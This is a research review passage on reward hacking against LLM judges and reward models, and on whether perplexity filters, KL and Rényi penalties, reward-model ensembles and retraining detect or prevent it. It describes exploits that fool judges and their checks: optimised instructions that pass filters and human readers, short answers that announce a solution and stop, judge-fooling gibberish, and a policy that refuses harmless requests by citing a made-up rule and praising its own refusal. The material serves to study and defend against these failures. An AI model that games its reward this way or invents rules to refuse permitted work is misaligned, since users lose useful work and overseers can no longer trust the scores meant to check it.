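Here b is a baseline, such as the average score. Each update makes outputs that scored above the baseline more likely, so training can only reinforce outputs the policy has already produced. An output with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.01% chance of appearing among 100,000 samples. Training can still reach it gradually if partial versions also score well.

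This limit protects better against detector failures than against judge failures. The policy may never write a strange string that happens to get a low anomaly score, but it is much more likely to write an ordinary-looking answer that the judge overrates, even without any gradient from the judge.

Training rewards whatever raises the average score, so it favours ways of misleading the judge that work on many prompts, such as a tone or an opening phrase the judge likes, over one that works only once. This helps the developer, because a habit repeated across thousands of outputs is easier to spot than a single bad answer. The machine that always prints the same sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails can pass any number of tests that each look at one printout, but comparing two printouts would show that they are identical.

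A policy's freedom to write any text matters less if training keeps it close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that, without this constraint, a policy may drift and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Common training methods also limit the size of each update, which slows the drift, but the policy is still rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Wu and Hilton describe rare failures as a general result of training models to do well on average, and say that a change in the inputs can make these failures much more common. Training a policy changes the outputs the judge has to score, which supports treating training as a source of adversarial pressure. But Wu and Hilton single out changes chosen by an adversary as especially dangerous, and Karunanayake and colleagues set adversarial changes apart from other shifts because somebody designs them with malicious intent. Training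 selects a policy's outputs for high scores even without such intent.

The strongest reason to expect training to be safer than an attack is that the developer can update the judge. People can check the highest-scoring outputs, where overrated answers should be concentrated, and add corrected judgments to the judge's training data. Wu and Hilton caution that training a model on failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against other methods. This is a serious problem when defending against attackers, who can switch methods, but a smaller one for a developer who keeps using the same training algorithm. The developer still has to add the corrections before the policy learns to rely on a mistake, and the people checking have to recognise it, though they too could miss a wrong dose in a fluent answer.

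## Have optimisers fooled learned judges with ordinary-looking text?

Optimisers have fooled learned judges with readable text in several experiments. The most ordinary-looking answers got past both a perplexity filter and human readers, but they were no worse than the answers they replaced. People easily recognised the exploits that clearly lowered quality, although other learned judges sometimes missed them.

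### Training a model to write instructions

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Lisa Alazraki and colleagues linked three language models. One reads a question and writes instructions for answering it. A second follows the instructions and writes an answer. The third is the judge, which gives the answer a score from 1 to 10 without seeing the instructions. Reinforcement learning changes only the first model, so that its instructions maximise

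average of R(q, c)

where q is a question, c is the second model's answer and R is the judge's score.

The objective has no term for the fluency of the answers and doesn't need one, because the second model keeps its original parameters and writes about as fluently as before. The instructions were sometimes much stranger. One trained model's instructions repeated the same phrases over and over but still raised the score. A detector run on the instructions might have flagged them, but a detector attached to the judge would receive only the answers.

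Training used at most 128,000 scores from the judge, which cost about $500. That was not many more scores than the runs by Baldo and colleagues used. Alazraki and colleagues then tested three answering models on 160 questions covering writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects.

| Model writing the answers | Score without instructions | Score with instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
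| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

The gain for Llama 3.1 70B is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.59. The gains for the other two models are clearer.

Three judges that were not used in training (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku) also scored Command R7B's new answers 0.31 to 0.49 points higher, so checking with a second judge would not have exposed the exploit.

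### What the filter and the readers noticed

Alazraki and colleagues compared their method with five simpler ways of influencing a judge. They ran a perplexity filter with ten-token windows, set to flag at most 5% of untouched answers. They also asked 16 machine-learning experts, who knew about all the attacks, to mark the answers they thought had been manipulated. The table gives the results for Command R7B.

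| Change to the answer | Gain in judge's score | Flagged by filter | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | At most 5% | 12% |
| Padding to make it longer | 0.02 | 9% | 49% |
| A claim that most people rated it highly | 0.03 | 7% | 100% |
| An invented book citation | 0.11 | 12% | 96% |
| A draft followed by a polished version | 0.32 | 34% | 95% |
| An optimised four-word phrase | 0.12 | 96% | 97% |
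| Optimised instructions | 0.64 | 10% | 14% |

Like the early jailbreak suffixes, the four-word phrase came from a search over words that ignored fluency, and the filter caught nearly every case. The claim of popularity is ordinary English, so the filter missed it, but every reader noticed it. Only the optimised instructions got past both the filter and the readers, and they raised the score most.

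The filter flagged these answers at least twice as often as untouched ones, so some may have contained slightly less predictable passages. But a filter that misses 90% of cases would give a developer little protection. The readers marked about 57 answers of each kind, so the difference between 14% and 12% is about one answer.

Other attacks on judges have got past perplexity filters. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an optimised attack that three detectors, two of them based on perplexity, missed 40% to 100% of the time. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues wrote a fixed, uninformative response that passed a windowed perplexity filter. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers was 59.5%, or 76.8% after adjusting for length.

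### Were the answers worse?

The judge would have been right to raise its scores if the optimised instructions had produced better answers, so Alazraki and colleagues checked whether they had. On mathematics and reasoning questions, which have an answer key, average accuracy over the three models was 45.9% without the instructions and 44.2% with them. People also rated Command R7B's answers from 1 to 10, without knowing which had been written with the instructions. The average rating was 6.22 without the instructions and 6.24 with them.

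The judge had therefore raised its scores by 0.64 points for answers that people rated the same. The optimiser gained these points without improving the answers, but it didn't make them worse either. This failure is much milder than that of Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, whose outside score fell while the judge's score rose. People gave only 240 ratings to each set, so they could have missed a small change in quality in either direction.

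Scores for Command R7B's mathematics answers rose most, from 3.43 to 6.51, even though the judge had correct answers to compare them with. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge was rewarding layout, since the new answers set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs under clear headings. If they are right, the fault lies with the judge rather than the detector, because good answers often look like that too.

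The optimiser could influence the answers only by instructing a fixed model, which limited how far their quality could fall. Ordinary training changes the answering model itself and can move its outputs much further.

### Exploits that appeared during training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an exploit by accident while training a policy on questions with known answers. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, received the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. In one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy wrote that a solution would follow and then stopped, and the judge accepted these answers.

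The phrases themselves are common in good answers. Only the early ending is strange, and perplexity may hardly register it. Suppose a phrase has five tokens, each with a probability of one in two, and the chance of the answer ending there is one in a million. The perplexity of the five tokens is 2. Counting the end of the answer as a sixth token raises it to

(2⁵ × 10⁶)^(1/6) ≈ 18

which is still ordinary for a whole text. A filter that scored the ending separately would see the one-in-a-million event.

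Other checks would have caught the collapse, because average output length dropped sharply and the policy's output probabilities moved far from those of the starting model. A better judge would also have helped. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty replies, including single punctuation marks, on a set of general questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%.

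Some researchers look for such exploits on purpose. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search that balances the reward model's score against the likelihood of each token, because following the score alone may produce incoherent text. AutoDAN did much the same for jailbreaks. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched among short continuations to which the judge assigned high probability, and found low-perplexity strings that made most of the general-purpose judges they tested accept wrong answers. The strings worked less well when added to a wrong solution than when they replaced it.

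Li and colleagues also removed every string that contained unusual symbols, formatting markers or words associated with a verdict. This nearly eliminated the problem for one judge but barely reduced it for another, which could also be fooled by ordinary words.

Retraining the judge worked better in both studies. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to the training data. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the empty replies, although none of the ten was in its training data. Li and colleagues trained policies in 20 runs against an original judge and 20 against a retrained one. The policy collapsed into fooling the judge in several of the runs with the original judge and in none with the retrained one.

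### An exploit that also fooled the check

Developers often check for reward hacking by asking a stronger judge to score the policy's outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found an exploit that passed this check. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the stronger judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, and then trained policies against those smaller judges.

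Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. When policies were trained on these, the training judge's score rose while the stronger judge's fell, as usual. Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, as the stronger judge did. Policies trained on these got rising scores from both judges, so the training appeared to have worked.

Liu and colleagues read one policy's outputs and found that it was refusing harmless requests. It cited a made-up rule against the request and added a note praising its own refusal. More than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. They rewrote the instructions for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to warn it about the trick, but it was still fooled.

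The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, above the scores of several much stronger models. On the hard-prompts part, the policy scored 39.1%.

This is clear reward hacking, because someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal has received nothing useful. Liu and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so we don't know whether a filter would have flagged the outputs. The text was readable, but a person would notice the problem after reading one answer. The scores rose fastest only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter run could have missed the exploit.

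### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

A distributional penalty should be most useful when a judge rewards text that nobody would mistake for an answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models do this. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning, but used a fixed rule to replace the tokens in its output with others before the reward model scored it. This turned readable text into fragments of code, punctuation and many languages. The optimiser received only scores and learned which outputs scored well after the replacement.

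Zhang and colleagues tested two scrambling rules on two reward models, with eight outputs for each of 100 prompts. Rule A decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and rule B shuffled the vocabulary at random. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of outputs that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
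|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Optimised gibberish, rule A | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Optimised gibberish, rule B | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The reward models correctly gave random tokens low scores. With rule B, the Llama-based model also scored the scrambled text low before training began, at −18.2 on average. Errors on strange text were therefore rare, but optimisation found them. Someone who tested the reward model only on random text would have concluded that it handled gibberish well.

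The size of the error matters for a deduction. Suppose the anomaly score is the logarithm of perplexity, and that the gibberish has a perplexity of 1,000 and GPT-5's answers 10. The judge prefers the rule B gibberish by 26.3 points, so λ must exceed

26.3 / log(1,000/10) ≈ 5.7

At that setting, a good answer with a perplexity of 20 would lose about four points compared with an equally good one at 10. A veto avoids this penalty. With a threshold of 500, it would pass both good answers and reject the gibberish, however highly the judge scored it.

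Zhang and colleagues did not test a perplexity filter, and their examples might not get past one. The examples repeat many fragments, which lowers perplexity, as repeated punctuation did in Alon and Kamfonas's work. A filter that scores the text in windows would be more likely to catch the first appearance of each fragment.

An ordinary policy would also be much less likely to find this gibberish, because it starts from fluent text. In this experiment, the scrambling step made the search start from strange texts.

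### Outputs on which two judges disagree

Gibberish is strange by any standard, but a judge can also badly overrate text that is only a little odd. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for such errors by comparing two reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find outputs x that

maximise R₁(x) − λ·R₂(x), subject to R₁(x) > T

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and T is the average R₁ of an ordinary model's answers. The constraint ensures that the output's R₁ is above this average. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so that the search favours outputs that the second model scores low.

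Suppose both models' scores average zero on ordinary answers. Output A scores 4 and 2, and output B scores 1 and −1. The two scores differ by 2 points for each output, so at λ = 1 the outputs tie. But both models rate A above average, so it may simply be a good answer. At λ = 2, A gets 4 − 2 × 2 = 0 and B gets 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3, so the search picks B, which one model rates above average and the other below.

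Disagreement between reward models does not prove that an output is bad, so Bukharin and colleagues asked four people and two language models to compare the outputs their attack found with other answers. The people did not know which method had produced each answer. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the worse answer. The table compares the percentage success rates of Adv-RM and a policy trained on the reward model for three times the best number of steps.

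| Reward model attacked | Long training, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24 | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 18 | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human raters compared only about 50 answers for each method, but the gaps are large. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, the raters confirmed 83% of the finds, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have thought the reward model was much safer than it was.

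Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork overrated answers that only repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated answers without punctuation. A windowed perplexity filter would probably catch the nonsense, but it might well miss the repeated question, because a language model can easily predict a copy of a question that is already in its context.

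The exploits hardly transferred between models, with weak transfer involving Skywork and none between the two Nemotron models. Adv-RM's objective partly explains this, because it rejects outputs that the second reward model also scores highly, so the result is weaker evidence for using several judges than it seems. Alazraki and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had no such term in their objectives, and their exploits did transfer to other judges. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss errors that all the reward models share.

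Disagreement also predicted the quality of ordinary answers poorly. In a test that used a larger reward model's score as the true quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the answers Adv-RM found. A penalty on disagreement could therefore deter extreme outputs but add mostly noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues then used the successful attacks to repair the reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an Adv-RM output, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. The new model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and policies could train on it for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The process took about three times as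 much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

### Which detector could see which exploit?

| Exploit | Perplexity filter | Another judge | Person reading the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised instructions | Missed 90% | Missed by three judges | Missed 86% |
| Fixed, uninformative response | Missed | Caught by two Llama 3 judges | Not tested, but obvious |
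| Announcing a solution and stopping | Not tested | Caught by some judges | Not tested, but obvious |
| Refusals with self-praise | Not tested | Missed by two judges | Caught |
| Optimised gibberish | Not tested, probably caught | Not tested | Not tested, but obvious |
| Adv-RM's finds | Not tested | Caught, by design | Caught 79% to 100% |

None of these optimisers was penalised for producing text that a filter would flag, so even the exploits a filter would catch show only how it performs against attacks that weren't adapted to evade it. More than half of the perplexity column is also empty, because most of the researchers were testing whether a judge would fail rather than whether a filter would catch the exploit.

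Only the optimised instructions got past all three checks, and they are also the only exploit in the table that left quality unchanged. That may partly reflect how researchers identify exploits. They usually rely on people to identify bad outputs, so an answer that fooled both them and the judge would look like an improvement. Questions with an answer key, such as the mathematics and reasoning problems that Alazraki and colleagues used, are the exception.

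## Do distributional penalties hold when a model is trained against a learned judge?

The optimisers in those experiments were not penalised for writing unusual text. When other researchers trained policies with such a penalty, it usually reduced or delayed reward hacking, and in a few runs it prevented reward hacking for as long as training lasted.

### What does the KL penalty measure?

The usual penalty compares the policy π with a reference policy π_ref, normally the model that training started from. The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

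average of r(x) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here τ is the weight of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over the policy's own outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log[π(x) / π_ref(x)]

It is zero if the two policies give every output the same probability. Splitting the logarithm shows how it relates to perplexity:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of [−log π_ref(x)] − average of [−log π(x)]

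For a text of n tokens, −log π_ref(x) is n times the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the reference policy. The second average is the policy's entropy, which is high when its outputs vary. The KL penalty is therefore larger for improbable text, as a perplexity penalty is, but smaller if the policy writes many different texts. A policy that gave the same fluent answer every time would therefore receive a larger penalty because of the repetition.

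The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not how far its answers are from the judge's training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the answers people compare to train the judge usually come from a model other than the policy. In one of their tasks, a 52-billion-parameter model had written those answers, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. If the reference policy often writes a certain kind of answer, the policy can keep writing it without increasing the KL penalty, even if the judge's training data contained nothing similar. The penalty also discourages answers that closely resemble the judge's training data if the reference policy rarely writes them.

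### How a small KL can buy a large score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so that an error of a million has a probability of about 10⁻¹². Take one output with that error e and that reference probability q, and let the policy raise its probability to α = 10⁻³. Then

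added score ≈ α·e = 10⁻³ × 10⁶ = 1,000

KL ≈ α·log(α/q) = 10⁻³ × log(10⁹) ≈ 0.02

The other 999 outputs in every thousand stay as they were. The penalty would cancel the gain only if τ were above about 50,000.

The same change barely raises the average score when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, the error exceeded with probability 10⁻¹² is only about 28. Raising the probability of an output with that error to 10⁻³ still produces a KL of about 0.02, but it adds only about 0.03 to the average score, so the penalty outweighs the gain for any τ above about 1.4.

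The heavy-tailed case gets worse as the errors get larger. Each row below adds 1,000 to the average score when the tail is 1/x².

| Size of the error | Reference probability | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |

If a judge's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies become no better than the reference policy as the limit approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

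They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average quality of the best policy without limit.

Independence between the judge's error and an answer's quality is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because a large error is more common than extraordinary quality. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why quality falls in practice even when a reward model looks light-tailed.

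The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it, because a policy is very unlikely ever to sample an output with a probability of 10⁻¹². A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the judge's score, but that would be a mistake where extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a program that trades shares.

### Do real judges have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the seven-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

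Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster version of GCG. The best string scored 2.24, but its probability under the chat model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it for 1% of outputs would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny share of the possible strings, so it could have missed larger errors.

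Some errors are larger, and the optimised gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers scored as much as 26 points higher on average. However, a fluent reference policy would give such text a very low probability. If it gave each token in a 100-token string a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence of about 690 from it. Any τ above 0.04 would then cancel a 26-point advantage. The KL penalty is much weaker against a fluent answer that the judge overrates, because the reference policy may already write such answers fairly often.

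Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test the effect of a heavy tail, they created one by raising the size of each score to a power, such as the eighth, which turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. This kept the ranking of answers the same but made the best scores far more influential. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the altered scores and checked its quality with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

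They compared this with a penalty based on Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

D₂(π‖π_ref) = log( average of π(x) / π_ref(x) )

D₂ takes the logarithm after averaging the probability ratios, whereas KL divergence takes it before, so a huge ratio on a rare output affects D₂ much more. In the example with the error of a million, the ratio is 10⁹ on one output in a thousand. The average ratio is about 10⁶, so D₂ is about 13.8, while the KL divergence is only 0.02. If D₂ had to stay at or below 0.02, the policy could give the output a probability of at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the gain would shrink from 1,000 to 0.14.

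In the experiments, policies trained with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 typically improved and then levelled off. Part of this stability may come from a stricter penalty, because Zhang and colleagues gave these divergences the same weight as the KL, and they are never smaller than it. The heavy tail was also artificial, so the collapse shows what could happen with a KL penalty rather than what happens with current judges.

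### Pessimism from several judges

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the result. This invented example uses λ = 0.5.

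| Answer | Scores from five judges | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad answer that fools four judges | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The pessimistic rules reject the answer that fools four judges, but no rule can reject the one that fools all five.

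Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores but must pay for doing so. The payment is b times the KL between the shifted weights and the original ones. If the adversary makes the total of the average score and the payment as low as possible, the result is

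pessimistic score = −b·log( average of exp(−rᵢ/b) )

where rᵢ is the score from judge i. When b is very large, the adversary can't afford to shift any weight and the formula gives the mean. As b approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

For the answer with scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, the formula gives 6.5 at b = 10, 3.6 at b = 1 and 2.2 at b = 0.1. The variance rule gives nearly the same results at b = 10 and b = 1, but at b = 0.1 it gives −22, far below any judge's score. A variance estimate from five judges is also typically off by about 71%.

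Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the KL weight τ so that developers don't have to tune λ separately, though they note that the two need not be equal. At a KL weight of 0.01, λ would be 50, which is much larger than the values Coste and colleagues used, such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, so it is unclear whether their setting would work better.

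Developers can also build pessimism into a single judge. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained on an ordinary reward model with those trained on a version fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Policies trained on the ordinary model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it. This suggests that a KL penalty makes up for a judge's overrating but holds the policy back when the judge does not overrate.

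### Do ensembles remove reward hacking?

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller judges on those labels. In some tests, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

When the answer with the highest combined score was chosen from up to 12,500 samples, true quality did not decline under either pessimistic rule, but it did under the mean when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single judge, preventing the decline took a KL weight of 0.2 and left the policy significantly worse.

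The variance between judges helps explain the improvement. With the flipped labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser moved towards outputs on which the judges disagreed, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences in two of their three tasks, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But two reward models built from different language models picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

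On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Using five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and using five built on different language models raised it to 90%.

Even the more varied ensembles allowed some exploits. Only about 8% of the answers in one set of human preferences were lists, but about half of the policy's answers were lists after it was trained against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the judges rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the judges rewarded factual accuracy. These habits could not be detected from disagreement between the judges, because all the judges rewarded them.

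Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the judges may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Sun and colleagues tested five reward models and found that their uncertainty barely rose on unfamiliar material, which fits this explanation.

A KL penalty would not discourage the lists much either. If the reference policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, the policy could raise the share to 50% with a KL divergence of only about 0.6. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.006 points.

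The two studies probably differ because their judges' errors had different sources. In the first, the errors came mainly from flipped labels, limited data and the judges' small size, and such errors can vary from one judge to another. In the second, all the judges could learn the same bias from the preference data. The first study also trained its judges on the starting policy's own answers, so its KL penalty did measure distance from the judges' training data.

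Policies in the second study showed more reward hacking when PaLM 2, which had not trained on the preference data, compared their answers than when the larger reward model evaluated them. The larger reward model had trained on the same preferences as the judges, so it could share their mistakes.

A later experiment avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that training against several evaluators gave a smoother score than training against one. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined score kept rising.

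*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that giving less weight to rewards on which an ensemble or a group of annotators disagrees reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. The method assumes that larger reward errors come with more disagreement, which was not true of the lists and the overlong summaries.

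### A penalty on the judge's own features

Miao and colleagues' penalty is the closest to the simplest form of the proposal. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which failed badly on images under attack, but measures it in the reward model's compressed features. The reward model's training favours features that help predict which answer people preferred, and penalises any other information the features contain about the answers.

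Like the KL penalty, this penalty measures distance from the starting policy's answers, not from the judge's training data. But a policy can rephrase an answer with little penalty if the reward model's features stay about the same.

Miao and colleagues trained four language models with the new reward model, using their feature penalty, a KL penalty or neither, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy with the feature penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

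| Policy | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against KL | Harmlessness, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28–24 | 39–16 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Mistral 7B | 32–19 | 42–20 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32–28 | 35–20 | 51–17 | 32–28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26–21 | 44–18 | 62–17 | 32–26 |

Policies trained with the feature penalty won more comparisons than they lost in every case. The penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where the policy without it still showed some reward hacking late in training. On the helpfulness prompts, the new reward model had already removed the visible hacking. For example, Llama 2 trained with the new reward model and no penalty beat the version trained with a standard reward model by 59% to 14%, and adding the penalty only widened the margin to 60% against 11%. Most of the benefit on these prompts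 therefore came from the new reward model rather than from penalising unfamiliar outputs.

The policies trained directly against the penalty, so any output that combined a high score with a small distance would have earned them the full reward. They did not visibly exploit any such output before the runs ended. This is better evidence for a distributional penalty than any test on a fixed set of outputs.

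This evidence is still much weaker than the evidence from attacks on images. In the main experiments, nobody searched for bad answers with high scores and small distances, either by using the reward model's gradients or by training a policy to find them, as in Adv-RM. In addition, GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, using a list of known signs such as excessive caution and repetition. An exploit that also fooled GPT-4 would have looked like an improvement, as the self-praising refusals did to GPT-4.1.

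Compressing the features may hide some mistakes, such as a wrong dose, because training encourages the reward model to discard details that did not affect which answers people preferred.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues took a different approach to the counselling and fiction runs in which "Okay" and "galactic" had spread. Their method, Dynalize, doesn't measure how unfamiliar an output is. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their scores and looks for bad habits that the judge seems to reward. It can then add one penalty, written as a description of the habit. A second language model checks every new output against the current list, and the reward becomes

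r(x) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that x triggers)

The method drops a penalty once no output in a training step triggers it. The table compares this with training on the judge alone. The peak and final scores come from outside benchmarks.

| Run | Peak | Final | Judge's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, judge alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
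| Fiction, judge alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the judge's score but improved the outside scores. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. However, a different grader found a similar final gap (4.06 against 3.54). Both runs still ended slightly below their peaks, so the penalties may have slowed the decline without stopping it.

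The method compares many outputs at once, so it can catch habits such as the repeated "Okay". By the end of training on the judge alone, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had identified, and the average reply showed more than four. With the penalties, the average was below two.

Showing the judge more of the conversation did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues also trained policies on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies, so the judge could see when a reply repeated an earlier one. The outside score still rose and then fell.

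They also tried to repair the judge by retraining it on the original 30,000 or so examples plus about 15,000 new pairs. Each new pair matched a highly rated reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one penalty. The retrained judge was about as accurate as the old one on a standard test set (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a new policy against it, the judge's score again rose while the outside score improved and then declined, and most of the exploits were new.

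After Baldo and colleagues retrained the judge once to correct its mistakes, the same training algorithm found different ones. This weakens the argument that a developer can keep up with reward hacking by correcting the judge. Bukharin and colleagues had more success when they retrained a reward model on the examples Adv-RM found, but they used two rounds of retraining. In both cases, retraining left exploits that a long enough run could find.

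Evolving penalties have a similar limit, because they work only after a pattern has appeared in the policy's outputs, and only if the language model reading the sample flags it as a fault.
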